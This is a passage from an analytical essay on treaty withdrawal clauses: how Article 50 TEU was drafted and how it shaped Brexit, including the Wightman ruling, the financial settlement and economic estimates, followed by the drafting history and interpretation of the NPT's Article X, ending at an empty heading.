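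The methods explain part of this conflict. Huysmans's 54 points are relative to countries such as France and Germany, so candidate delegates could be much more likely than delegates from those countries to want free exit, even while many of them wanted conditions. Ganderson and colleagues also describe many of the candidates' amendments as quite mild. Because joint amendments seem to count once for each signatory, a single centre-right proposal with 22 names weighs heavily in their totals.

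Ganderson and colleagues' own table of arguments gives Huysmans some support. About 59 per cent of the arguments from central and eastern European candidates favoured a right to leave, compared with 36 per cent from existing members other than Britain and Denmark. British and Danish delegates made no arguments against it. Fear of being outvoted therefore seems a good explanation for the demand for this right. It does not explain why the Union got so much control over the procedure, which Ganderson and colleagues explain better.

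### The five paragraphs

Under paragraph 1, any member may decide to leave "in accordance with its own constitutional requirements". It need not give reasons or first complete a minimum period of membership. National law governs the decision, and EU law governs the departure that follows. Hillion infers that the European Council could wait before accepting a notice if a national court was still examining the decision, and could question a decision taken by a government that had just stripped its parliament or courts of their powers. On this reading, the clause would work least smoothly for the kind of regime Kerr expected to use it. The text gives the European Council no express power to refuse a notice.

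Under paragraph 2, the departing state notifies the European Council, but the article sets no form or deadline for this, so the state chooses when the two years begin. The other leaders can only apply pressure, as they did after the British referendum of June 2016, when they asked for notice "as quickly as possible" and refused to negotiate before it arrived. Once they have it, they set the guidelines, and the Union must try to reach an agreement on the arrangements for withdrawal. Article 50 does not require the departing state to do the same. It can let the two years run out, although Hillion thinks its general obligation to cooperate sincerely with the Union still applies until it leaves.

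The Council approves the agreement by a qualified majority after the European Parliament consents. This majority is 72 per cent of the remaining states, or at least 20 of 27, representing 65 per cent of their population. The article does not require national ratification, so a single government cannot hold up the deal, whereas any of the ten members could have held up Greenland's departure.

Paragraph 3 sets the date of exit. The EU treaties stop applying to the state when the withdrawal agreement takes effect or, failing that, two years after notice. Twelve months is more common in other treaties. The European Council can extend the period only if the departing state and the leaders of all the other members agree. A single government can therefore block an extension, although twenty may be enough to approve the terms of exit. The article limits neither the length nor the number of extensions.

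Paragraph 4 excludes the departing state's leader and ministers from the other members' discussions and votes on its withdrawal. The leader and ministers still take part in all other business, including votes on laws that may never apply to their country. Hillion doubts that this continued participation is democratic and would read the exclusion broadly. The exclusion does not cover the state's members of the European Parliament, although Parliament must approve the withdrawal agreement.

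Under paragraph 5, a state that has left can rejoin only through Article 49, the same accession procedure that applies to countries that have never been members. Every member must agree to admit it and ratify the terms. There is no minimum waiting period.

### What the text left open

The final article has no rules for a departure without an agreement, although the Praesidium had raised the problem in April 2003. The withdrawal agreement must take "account of the framework" for future relations, but the article does not specify whether the two sides should negotiate that framework before, during or after the withdrawal talks. Hillion expected the agreement to deal mainly with technical matters, such as budget payments and transitional periods, and to leave trade and other cooperation to a later treaty.

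The most serious gap was that Article 50 does not say whether a state can revoke its notice. A state that could do so alone might use notice to see what terms it could get, then stay if it disliked them. Without that power, a new government or a second referendum might come too late to keep the state in. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but Hillion regarded Article 50 as a special rule that displaced the general law on withdrawal. He found its wording ambiguous. Paragraph 3 provides that the treaties "shall cease to apply" and mentions only a change of date, which suggests that notice is final. Yet he thought the other members might still halt the process if the state had a genuine change of mind, perhaps by extending it long enough for the state to prove its renewed commitment.

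Kerr, who wrote Article 50, insisted in 2017 that a state could change its mind, while British ministers maintained that it could not. Bush (2017) pointed out in *The author of Article 50 says it can be reversed* that only the Court of Justice could decide whether Britain could revoke its notice alone or needed the other members' approval. The Court decided this in December 2018, in the *Wightman* case.

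## How Article 50 shaped Brexit

On 23 June 2016 British voters voted by 51.9 to 48.1 per cent to leave the EU. Britain remained a member for another three years and seven months, and followed EU rules for eleven months after that. Article 50 governed when exit talks could begin, what would happen if they failed and who could prolong them. It left open how closely Britain would stay tied to the EU's economy and how British institutions would approve the result, and these questions caused most of the trouble in London.

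### From the vote to the notice

David Cameron, the prime minister who called the referendum, had told Parliament that he would give notice straight after a vote to leave. He resigned instead, and his successor, Theresa May, waited until March 2017 to give it. The other members refused to negotiate before then, and May used part of the delay to decide what she wanted. In January 2017 she announced that Britain would leave the single market, whose members share rules on goods, services and workers, and the customs union, whose members charge common tariffs. Article 50 did not require Britain to leave either one. Norway, for example, belongs to the single market without being in the EU.

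The government also had to fight a court case over who could give notice, a question Article 50 leaves to each state's constitution. Ministers relied on the royal prerogative, the Crown's traditional power to make and end treaties. Gina Miller, an investment manager, argued that they needed Parliament's authority, and on 24 January 2017 the UK Supreme Court agreed by eight judges to three. According to Fairclough's (2017) summary in *New Judgment*, the majority reasoned that an Act of 1972 had made EU law an independent and overriding source of British law for as long as the Act remained in force, and that ministers could not remove that source alone by leaving the EU. All eleven judges agreed that the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures had no veto.

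The *Miller* ruling barely affected the timetable. According to Solicitors Journal's *Triggering article 50*, the House of Commons had already passed a resolution calling on ministers to give notice by 31 March 2017. Parliament then passed a very short Act allowing the prime minister to do so, and May gave notice on 29 March.

The Miller case also affected, less obviously, how people understood Article 50. Sari (2016), in *Reversing a Withdrawal Notification under Article 50 TEU*, points out that both sides told the courts that Britain could not take back a notice once given. This helped Miller's lawyers, because it meant that giving notice would by itself make the loss of EU rights certain. The government had reason to agree because it had ruled out changing course. The High Court accepted the point, and the Supreme Court assumed it was correct without deciding. Sari argued that it was wrong,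 and noted that it appealed to Brexit supporters, who could use it to protect the referendum result from a later change in public opinion.

### The default and the order of the talks

Britain's notice under Article 50, given on 29 March 2017, changed what would happen if the two sides failed to agree. Until then, Britain would have remained a member. Once it had given notice, it would leave automatically on 29 March 2019, with no arrangements for trade, for citizens living abroad or for the Irish border. Greenland, by contrast, would have stayed in the Community if its negotiations had failed.

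Leaving without a deal would have hurt both sides, but Britain more. In 2016 British exports to the other members were worth about 12 per cent of Britain's national income, while their exports to Britain were worth about 3 per cent of their own. Britain therefore had more reason to make concessions as the deadline approached, and it could not postpone the deadline without the consent of all 27 other governments.

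The EU used this position to fix the order of the talks. Under guidelines that the 27 leaders adopted on 29 April 2017, Britain had to make "sufficient progress" on three subjects before the EU would discuss trade: the rights of citizens living on the other side's territory, the money Britain owed, and the border between Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic. Article 50 does not prescribe this order. The British government argued that both sets of talks should run in parallel, because the withdrawal agreement must take account of the framework for future relations. David Davis, the minister for Brexit, predicted that the order would be "the row of the summer", but he accepted it on the first day of talks, 19 June 2017. By then Britain had used almost three of its 24 months, partly on a general election in which May lost her majority.

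The order of the talks prevented Britain from offering money in exchange for access to the EU's market. The EU agreed to move on only after the two sides reached an outline agreement on the three subjects in December 2017, including a payment that the British government put at £35–39 billion. Even then, the Article 50 talks produced only a political declaration on future trade, because the EU maintained that it could conclude a trade treaty with Britain only after Britain had left.

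### Whether Britain could change its mind

In December 2017 six members of the Scottish, British and European parliaments and a barrister, Jolyon Maugham, asked a Scottish court whether Britain could revoke its notice unilaterally. The British government replied that the question was hypothetical because it had no intention of revoking, and the first judge agreed. An appeal court disagreed, reasoning that members of Parliament would soon vote on the exit deal and needed to know whether staying in was an option besides the deal and no deal. It referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on it in *Wightman and Others v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2018).

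All the parties that took a position agreed that a state could revoke its notice before it left, but they disagreed about whether it needed permission. The Council and the Commission wanted to require the unanimous consent of the European Council, because they feared that states would otherwise use revocation as a tactic. A state could revoke just before the two years ran out, then give notice again to start a new two-year period. By repeating this, it could negotiate for as long as it liked. It could also threaten to revoke unless the EU improved its offer.

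The full Court of Justice ruled on 10 December 2018 that a state may revoke its notice to leave without anyone's permission. Under Article 50, a state notifies the European Council of its "intention" to leave, and the Court reasoned that an intention is neither final nor irrevocable. It also reasoned that the decision to leave is a state's own sovereign choice and that, because Article 50 has no separate rule on revocation, the same principle applies to a decision to stay.

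Third, the Court argued that because no country can be forced to join the Union, none should be forced out after changing its mind through its own democratic process. Forcing a country out would also take rights from millions of EU citizens, and a single government could have caused this if revocation had required unanimous consent. The Court also found support in the drafting history, since the Convention had rejected amendments that would have made leaving harder or guarded against abuse. Having already reached its conclusion from EU law, the Court cited Article 68 of the Vienna Convention only as confirmation. That article lets states revoke a notice before it takes effect.

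The Court ruled that a state can revoke its notice only if it decides to do so according to its own constitutional requirements and notifies the European Council in writing. It must do this before a withdrawal agreement takes effect or, if there is none, before the two years and any extension run out. The revocation must also be "unequivocal and unconditional". Revocation ends the withdrawal procedure, and the state remains a member on the same terms as before.

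These conditions only partly address the Council and Commission's worry. They rule out a revocation that depends on a better offer or is openly meant to gain time. But the judgment sets no waiting period before a state may give notice again, and it would be hard to prove that a government that revoked in March already planned to give new notice in June. Politics is probably the stronger safeguard, because a government elected to leave would have to tell its voters that it was staying, and then reverse itself again. The threat to revoke is also weaker than the Council and Commission suggested, because it works only on members that would rather see the state leave.

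Under *Wightman*, the deadline also could not legally force Britain to leave without a deal, because Britain could cancel its departure alone at any time. A delay required the unanimous agreement of the European Council, so the only way Britain could avoid a no-deal exit on its own was to give up Brexit.

### Deadlock, extensions and departure

Negotiators finished a withdrawal agreement in November 2018. Its most disputed part was the "backstop", which would have kept the whole United Kingdom in a customs union with the EU until the two sides found another way to avoid checks at the Irish border. The House of Commons rejected the agreement three times between January and March 2019.

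The Commons had this veto under an Act that Parliament passed in June 2018, not under Article 50. Most MPs opposed the deal and most also opposed leaving without one, a combination the drafters of Article 50 had not provided for. MPs also did not want to use the power to revoke the notice, which *Wightman* had confirmed. On 1 April 2019 Joanna Cherry, who had helped bring the case, proposed using that power if Britain was about to leave without a deal and Parliament would not accept that outcome. She lost by 292 votes to 191.

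Britain had to ask for more time. EU leaders moved the exit date to 12 April in March 2019, and then to 31 October in April. Most leaders were willing to offer a longer extension, but the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held out for a short one, and they compromised on 31 October. Because extensions required unanimous approval, the most impatient government had a strong influence on the date. No government refused an extension, perhaps because the other members, above all Ireland, also stood to lose from a sudden break.

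Boris Johnson replaced May in July 2019 and promised to leave on 31 October with or without a deal. Parliament passed a law requiring him to request a third extension, to 31 January 2020. In October he also negotiated a revised agreement, although the EU had insisted for months that it would not reopen the text. Under it, Northern Ireland would follow many EU rules on goods, with checks on products arriving from Great Britain, so the rest of the country could leave the customs union. Johnson won a large majority in December, Parliament approved the agreement, and Britain left on 31 January.

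Most people noticed little change at first, because the agreement included a transition period until 31 December 2020. Britain stayed in the single market and the customs union, obeyed EU rules and paid into the budget, but no longer had a vote. Article 50 does not provide for a transition. Without an agreement, the EU treaties would have stopped applying to Britain at once.

### The clause or the size of the economy

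Critics often complain that Article 50 made Britain negotiate from weakness, since it set a deadline and gave the EU control over extensions. Another explanation is that any country would struggle in talks with a neighbour several times its size that buys more than two-fifths of its exports.

If Article 50 had been the main cause of Britain's weak bargaining position, Britain should have done better after it left. In 2020 it negotiated a trade treaty as a non-member, when Article 50 no longer applied. The Trade and Cooperation Agreement, concluded on 24 December, kept trade free of tariffs and quotas, which mattered most to the EU because it sold more goods to Britain than it bought. The agreement did much less for services, where Britain had the surplus. This outcome favours the explanation based on the EU's greater size, but the test is imperfect because the end of the transition was another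 deadline, after which Britain would again have faced a sudden break. Johnson's government chose to keep that deadline, although the withdrawal agreement allowed the two sides to extend the transition by up to two years.

Greenland's exit suggests that size is not the whole explanation either. Greenland was far smaller than Britain and had no withdrawal clause, but it got money and market access because the Community wanted its fishing grounds. Britain had less that the other members needed, and they had a reason to be strict because generous terms might have encouraged more countries to leave.

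The imbalance in trade also made the deadline harder on Britain, because a deadline puts most pressure on whichever side would lose more when it passes. If a very large member were leaving a union of small ones, the same two years might put more pressure on those who stayed. Article 50's separate effect is clearest in the procedure, because the EU could refuse to talk before Britain gave notice and then set the order of subjects while time ran down. Britain's dependence on EU trade and May's decision to leave the single market better explain the economic terms it got. With only one departure to study, nobody can measure how much each factor contributed.

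### The financial settlement

Article 50 has no provision on money. The EU plans its spending over seven years, pays many of its bills long after committing the money, and owes pensions to its officials. In early 2017 lawyers disagreed about whether Britain, which had helped to approve this spending, would have to pay a share of it after leaving.

A House of Lords committee concluded in March 2017 that Britain could legally leave the EU without paying its outstanding EU budget obligations. In the committee's view, Article 50 displaced Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, which preserves obligations that arose before withdrawal. The committee also said the EU could not enforce a claim against Britain because the Court of Justice would lose its jurisdiction there. However, UK Parliament's *UK payments to EU budget could end with Brexit* reports the committee's warning that relying on this position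 would severely damage the prospects of agreement on wider issues.

In *The UK's Liability for Financial Obligations Arising out of Its EU Membership*, Waibel thought both of the committee's legal conclusions were probably wrong. He argued that Article 50 replaces only the Vienna Convention's procedural rules, for example by requiring two years' notice instead of the default one year. He reasoned that states do not give up a general rule of international law by failing to mention it, so Article 70 of the Convention still applied and Britain's existing debts survived. He also argued that the Court might keep its jurisdiction, because the EU's procedure against states that have "failed to fulfil an obligation" has no time limit.

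Waibel's argument about the debts is more convincing, since the committee inferred too much from an article that deals almost entirely with procedure. But his argument shows only that Britain owed something. The House of Lords EU Committee's *Brexit and the EU budget* (2017) shows how far the amount depended on choices the law did not settle. If Britain covered only pensions and spending already committed but not yet paid, at the lowest shares that witnesses suggested, the bill came to about €15 billion. If it also covered spending planned up to 2020, and its share was 15 per cent, based on its gross contribution, the total could exceed €60 billion.

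The withdrawal agreement replaced this disputed liability with an explicit treaty obligation. Britain pays its share of the commitments it would have funded as a member, and generally need not pay earlier than a member would. The share is its average contribution to the budget between 2014 and 2020, after its rebate. In return, the EU honours the funding it had already promised to British universities, researchers and local authorities. Britain also gets back, in twelve yearly instalments, the €3.5 billion it had paid into the European Investment Bank.

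HM Treasury's *The European Union Finances Statement 2025* (2026) puts the net cost of Britain's financial settlement with the EU at £30.9 billion. Britain had paid £25.7 billion of this by the end of 2025, and payments are forecast to continue until 2065. The total is below the £35–39 billion announced in 2017 mainly because Britain left ten months late and paid £6.9 billion in that time as an ordinary member. With that sum included, the total is £37.9 billion, within the original range.

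The settlement survived a change in British politics. In October 2019, when Britain seemed likely to leave without a deal, a Lords subcommittee reported that the country should honour its financial obligations either way. UK Parliament's *Deal or no deal the UK should honour its financial obligations* quotes the subcommittee's chairman, who feared for Britain's reputation and its future relations with the EU. The Lords had earlier focused on the strength of Britain's legal position, but were now more concerned about the harm that relying on it could do.

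### What leaving cost

Britain's output per head rose by only 6 per cent in real terms between the referendum in June 2016 and September 2025. Johnson and Johnson (2026), in *Singapore on Thames or the Sick Man of Europe?*, warn that the effect of Brexit cannot be judged from this figure alone, because growth was already weak before 2016, and the pandemic and the energy crisis followed. The pound's fall of about 10 per cent immediately after the vote is easier to attribute to Brexit. It raised consumer prices by an estimated 2.9 per cent over two years.

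To measure the long-term cost of Brexit, economists have to estimate how Britain would have grown if it had stayed in the EU. Bloom, Bunn and colleagues did this in two ways in *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They first compared Britain with 33 other advanced economies, which had grown at a similar rate in the ten years before the vote. By early 2025, British output per head was 6 to 10 per cent lower than this comparison implied, depending on how the countries were weighted. The average across five weighting methods was 8 per cent.

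The estimates depend heavily on how the comparison countries are weighted. One method, called a synthetic control, picks the mix of countries that best matches Britain's record before 2016. It gave the United States 61 per cent of the weight, and the United States has since grown unusually fast. The lowest estimate, 6 per cent, gives most weight to large economies close to Britain, so reliance on the United States cannot explain the whole gap. The nearby countries may themselves have lost trade because of Brexit, in which case 6 per cent is slightly too low.

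The second approach compares British firms with one another. Bloom and colleagues used a survey they had set up with the Bank of England in 2016 to study about 7,000 firms, which employ roughly a tenth of private-sector workers. They scored each firm's exposure to the EU before the vote on six measures, including exports, imports, migrant workers and the share of sales under EU regulation. They then tested whether growth changed more after 2016 at the more exposed firms, controlling for what each firm reported about the pandemic. This gives an estimate of about 6 per cent. It may be too low, because firms with no direct ties to the EU also suffered when their customers and suppliers did. But the more exposed firms had been growing at a different rate before the vote, so Bloom and colleagues had to assume that this difference would have continued.

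In the 2026 revision of the paper, Bloom and colleagues kept their estimate of the overall loss at 6 to 8 per cent by the end of 2025, but narrowed their estimate of lost business investment from 12 to 18 per cent to 12 to 13 per cent. Economists surveyed around the time of the referendum had expected an average long-run loss of about 4 per cent.

Other estimates are mostly a little lower. *Brexit knocked 6% off the UK economy* (Young, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of 5 per cent. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, assumes that Brexit will eventually reduce productivity by 4 per cent and both exports and imports by 15 per cent. According to the OBR's *Brexit analysis*, these figures come from outside studies, most of which predicted the effects of new trade barriers, so they do not separately measure what happened. The economist Julian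 Jessop accepts that Brexit did some harm but, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, calls the NBER estimate "almost entirely wrong". Other critics say such comparisons cannot properly separate the effects of Brexit from those of America's technology boom and Europe's energy crisis. That objection is strongest against the 8 per cent average, while the comparison between firms avoids much of it because they all operated in the same country.

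Only part of this cost can be due to Article 50. Young reports that about half of the loss came from shock and uncertainty in the years after the vote, and the rest from the trade barriers that followed Britain's exit from the single market and customs union in 2021. The clause probably added to the uncertainty, because each extension gave firms a new date on which Britain might leave without a deal. But the uncertainty began nine months before Britain gave notice, and talks about Northern Ireland continued into 2023. The trade barriers resulted from the kind of Brexit British governments chose. Springford and Spisak (2026) estimate in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum* that British exports to the EU are about 12 per cent lower and imports about 16 per cent lower than they would have been. They attribute most of this to leaving the single market.

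### Whether the clause made leaving likelier

Opponents of the withdrawal clause warned the Convention in 2003 that it would encourage campaigns to leave. Six years after the clause took effect, Britain voted to leave. The clause removed any doubt that Britain could leave lawfully, and a government promising a referendum no longer had to explain how it would carry out the result.

The evidence that Article 50 caused the 2016 vote is weak. Britain held a referendum on membership in 1975, and in 1981 Labour planned to leave, both without a withdrawal clause. Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving in 2016, treated Article 50 as something of a trap and hoped to start with informal talks instead of giving notice straight away.

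The clause more plausibly helped turn the vote into an exit. Between 2017 and 2019 Parliament could not agree on any form of Brexit. If Britain had needed a treaty that every member ratified, as Greenland did, this deadlock would have kept it in the Union. Under Article 50, preventing departure required revoking the notice or repeatedly asking for more time. After December 2018 supporters of staying could legally stop Brexit, but only with a majority in Parliament, while supporters of leaving could win by default if they blocked every alternative.

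No other member state has used the clause. Several parties that had considered leaving the EU backed away from the idea once they saw Britain's difficulties. Marine Le Pen promised French voters a referendum on membership in 2017, but her party had dropped the idea of leaving by the 2019 European elections. The Sweden Democrats gave up their demand for a referendum the same year. But the Alternative for Germany called for a German exit in its 2021 manifesto, and Geert Wilders's party in the Netherlands still promised a referendum when it won the 2023 election.

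Public opinion also moved towards staying. The European Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, asked people how they would vote in a referendum on EU membership. Between 2016–17 and 2020–22, support for leaving fell from about 29 to 15 per cent in Finland, from 24 to 16 per cent in France and from 14 to 11 per cent in Germany. Britain's experience is a likely reason, but the later interviews took place during the pandemic, when the EU bought vaccines and borrowed money jointly, and some came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Still, the figures are evidence against the prediction that one exit would quickly lead to others.

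## The NPT's Article X and the duty to state reasons

A state that leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has to name the events that led it to leave, whereas a member can leave the EU under Article 50 without giving reasons. The NPT dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament and not to help other countries obtain nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

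The exit terms matter because much of what a country needs for nuclear power also helps it build a bomb, and inspections can end with membership. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, points out that North Korea's inspection agreement with the IAEA was to last only while the country belonged to the NPT. A state could therefore acquire reactors and fuel technology as a member, then leave and use them for weapons.

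Article X(1) gives each party the right, "in exercising its national sovereignty", to withdraw "if it decides" that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's "subject matter" have put its "supreme interests" in jeopardy. The state must give three months' notice to all other parties and the UN Security Council, and the notice must include a statement of those events.

### From the test ban to the NPT

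Most of this wording comes from the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, trace the history of the wording in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005).

The Americans and British began with a much more detailed clause in their draft of August 1962. A state could leave if another party broke the treaty, or if a state outside it carried out explosions that endangered the withdrawing state's security. A state could also ask for a conference of all the parties to assess the situation. The Americans were thinking mainly of China, which they did not expect to join and which tested its first bomb in 1964.

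When the three governments met in Moscow in July 1963, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted no withdrawal clause. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, called one "absolutely essential", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, because the Senate might not ratify the treaty without it. *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18* gave Washington the text of his new draft, which still allowed withdrawal only after a breach or a forbidden explosion. A state would have to consult the others first and give at least 60 days' notice. It could give that notice only between 60 and 120 days after the event, which would have prevented it from using an old grievance as an excuse.

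Gromyko replied with a clause that mentioned only "extraordinary circumstances". Harriman wanted to replace this phrase with a reference to a nuclear explosion. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, Gromyko objected that such wording would point to some state, even an unnamed one, as a likely violator. He also said that any state was free to leave if it judged this necessary, and that no one could restrict that right. Bunn and Timerbaev add that he wanted to avoid any hint that the clause was about China.

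U.S. officials thought the Soviet version would make the treaty "totally illusory", since a party could cancel it on 90 days' notice for any reason. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* gave Harriman the counterargument that a state always has the power to abandon a treaty when its supreme interests are at stake, but has a right to do so only if another party violates the treaty, general international law makes an exception, or the treaty provides for withdrawal.

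On 20 July Gromyko offered to add that the circumstances must be "related to the contents of the treaty". The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22* reports that two days later Harriman asked only for a different English translation. "Contents" became "subject matter" and "circumstances" became "events", while the Russian text stayed the same. The Americans also gave up an article permitting peaceful nuclear explosions. The final *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests In The Atmosphere* (1963) required three months' notice to the other parties, but no explanation.

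American and Soviet drafters reused this clause for the NPT in 1967 and added two requirements, notice to the Security Council and the statement of events. Brazil objected to both. It argued that the UN Charter gave the Council duties relating to peace and security, not a part in "the mechanism of withdrawal from any treaty". The Council would also include states that did not belong to the NPT. Romania wanted to delete the statement because it thought each government should decide what its notice contained.

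The Soviet delegate answered in March 1968 that the other parties should hear the reasons directly from the departing state, and that the Council could do its job better if it did too. An American delegate had already said that the Council should discuss a situation that might affect international peace. The wording did not change, and neither delegate claimed, in the passages that Bunn and Timerbaev quote, that the Council would have to approve a withdrawal.

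### What the words require

The phrase "if it decides" governs all the conditions that follow, so the withdrawing state judges for itself whether they are met. The duty to explain also depends on the state's own judgement, because its statement need only cover events that it "regards" as having jeopardised its interests.

The treaty does not define "extraordinary events". Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, rejects limiting the phrase to events that the parties could not foresee or thought very unlikely, because many delegates in the 1960s mentioned another member's breach as a good reason to leave, and anyone can foresee a breach. The phrase is therefore broader than the Vienna Convention's rule on fundamental changes of circumstances, but it should still exclude ordinary international friction. Just Security's *How International Law Could Help Preserve Nonproliferation in East Asia*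 warns that the treaty would be in greater danger if having a nuclear-armed adversary were enough to justify withdrawal, because many states face nuclear threats.

Under Article X, the events must already have jeopardised the withdrawing state's supreme interests, at least in that state's own judgement. Brazil proposed to cover circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" a country's supreme interest, and Nigeria wanted to include developments likely to jeopardise national interests. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) describes both amendments, neither of which entered the treaty. A government that only expects a threat to its interests therefore has a weaker textual case than one that can point to a past event.

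It is harder to settle how closely the events must relate to the treaty's "subject matter". Bunn and Timerbaev take the subject to be the spread of nuclear weapons, which would exclude a military exercise with conventional forces. Evans finds it reasonable to include wider security concerns, since the treaty is meant to reduce conflict between states. The negotiating record partly supports the wider reading. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, mentioned the outbreak of war and the dissolution of NATO as possible grounds for withdrawal. West Germany and Italy feared losing NATO, and the withdrawal clause helped persuade them to forgo nuclear weapons. The treaty also does not define "supreme interests", though lawyers usually take it to mean national security.

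The three-month notice period is a quarter of the Vienna Convention's default. It suited the test ban treaty, which American officials imagined leaving in response to another country's explosion. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), CIA director John McCone accepts 60 to 90 days and prefers the shorter end. Under the NPT, the departing state is more likely to be the source of the danger, and the others need time to respond. The drafters nevertheless kept the three months, and Nielsen and Simpson found no record of any notable objection.

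### Whether anyone can reject the reasons

Bunn, Timerbaev and John Rhinelander, a former legal adviser to American arms control negotiators, argue that the right to leave is qualified. They note that Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty only as the treaty provides or with every party's consent, and that Article X permits withdrawal only because of certain events. They also reason that the drafters must have had a purpose in adding notice to the Security Council and a statement of events to a clause that had neither. Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that the Council and the other parties may judge whether the reasons are good enough.

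Bunn and Rhinelander argue in *NPT Withdrawal* that by accepting Article X, every member agreed in advance that the Security Council could act on its withdrawal. In their view, if the withdrawal might threaten peace, the Council could delay it, attach conditions or forbid it, and would keep this power after the three-month notice period ended.

In *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, Joyner reads the clause as self-judging because it refers to a "right" and to what the departing state "decides" and "regards". He finds nothing in the negotiations that contradicts this wording. In his view, other governments and the Council may criticise a state's reasons but cannot overrule them. The only limit is the general duty to perform treaties in good faith, which here means that the state must give its reasons sincerely and not as a pretext. Kirgis notes that the NPT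 has no procedure for deciding whether a state has met even this standard.

Joyner also adopts the international lawyer Masahiko Asada's argument that the notice rules are duties, not conditions for a valid withdrawal. On this view, a state that gives faulty notice may owe reparation, at least in theory, but it has still left the treaty. Asada compares the notice rules to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. States often fail to report, but he argues that their acts still count as self-defence.

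Joyner has the stronger argument about the reasons themselves. The Vienna Convention defers to Article X, where the test is what the departing state decides. Bunn and Timerbaev are right that the additions must have a purpose, but informing the Council is a purpose, and it is the one the Soviet delegate gave. They also cite Egypt's statement that withdrawal should not be "a matter of absolute discretionary power". Egypt said this in March 1966, well before the joint American-Soviet draft, so it is evidence of what Egypt wanted, not of how it understood the final text.

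Asada's point about notice is less secure. The Charter calls self-defence an "inherent" right, so the right does not depend on a report. But the United States held in 1963 that a right to withdraw had to come from the treaty or from some exception in general law. If so, the treaty's procedure could well be part of the right. Gromyko thought states had the right anyway, and Asada draws on Article X's reference to national sovereignty. Kirgis mentions a middle position, in which a state that gives too little notice leaves once three months have passed.

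### Valid withdrawal and the Council's powers

Part of this disagreement comes from confusing whether a state has validly left the NPT, which Article X determines, with what the Security Council may do about it, which the UN Charter determines. Under Chapter VII, the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force against a threat to the peace if at least nine of its 15 members agree and no permanent member vetoes.

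The Security Council can act without finding that anyone has broken a treaty. Kirgis argues that even if a withdrawal is proper and takes effect at once, the Council could treat it as a threat to the peace when the state is also expelling inspectors and restarting its nuclear plants. The Council could then order the state to readmit the inspectors, and the UN Charter would require the state to comply even though it had left the NPT.

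Bunn and Rhinelander call the UN Charter the Security Council's basic source of authority. In *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (2005), they quote Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a detailed history of the negotiations. Shaker thought the Council should examine the grounds for a withdrawal and might then impose sanctions. Yet Nielsen and Simpson quote him as calling the NPT's additions a brake on hasty withdrawal that did not limit "the basic right". These views are compatible if the right to withdraw comes from the treaty and the power to impose sanctions comes from the Charter.

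Governments have not treated Article X as allowing other states to veto a withdrawal. In 2007 the United States told an NPT meeting that the treaty "conveys no power to stop withdrawal from taking effect", even if other countries found the reasons frivolous. In 2004 Germany had proposed that members agree to bar a state from withdrawing while it was breaking the treaty or was accused of breaking it. That proposal would have been largely unnecessary if Article X already barred such withdrawals.

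Even Bunn and Rhinelander say only that the Security Council may intervene in a withdrawal, not that it must approve one. The distinction matters most when the Council cannot agree, because deadlock lets the state leave, as happened with North Korea, whereas an approval requirement would keep it in the treaty. The Council's five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, can each veto an order that would keep them or an ally in the treaty.

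### The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. Its withdrawal clause resembles Article X, but it requires six months' notice and does not require a state to notify the Security Council.

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Evans quotes the notice sent to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In it, the United States said that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist in 1991 and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. It added that since 1972 other states and groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction, that some had shown they were willing to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range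 missiles. It concluded that these events jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

Joyner says that the United States cited no specific extraordinary events clearly related to the subject of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He bases this on Bush's public statement, in which Bush complained that the treaty prevented the country from developing defences. The formal notice was better because it cited the spread of long-range missiles, which plainly bears on a treaty about missile defence. But the United States did not call any of the events in the notice extraordinary. Most were gradual developments, and the Soviet Union had been gone for ten years.

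On the self-judging reading, the withdrawal was lawful. The United States decided that the conditions existed, and there is little reason to doubt that it sincerely wanted missile defences. Joyner adds that no state, including Russia, challenged the reasons or the American right to decide alone. That evidence is useful but limited, because Russia may have seen nothing to gain from a legal argument.

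Bunn and Rhinelander also consider the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty lawful. They and Timerbaev distinguish it from an NPT withdrawal because the ABM Treaty did not involve the Security Council. But the ABM Treaty had the same kind of conditions and duty to explain, and they don't suggest that anyone could have stopped the United States by rejecting its explanation. Their claim that others can block an NPT withdrawal must therefore rest on the Council being among the recipients of the notice, which is weak support for a power to forbid withdrawal.

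### What the explanation is for

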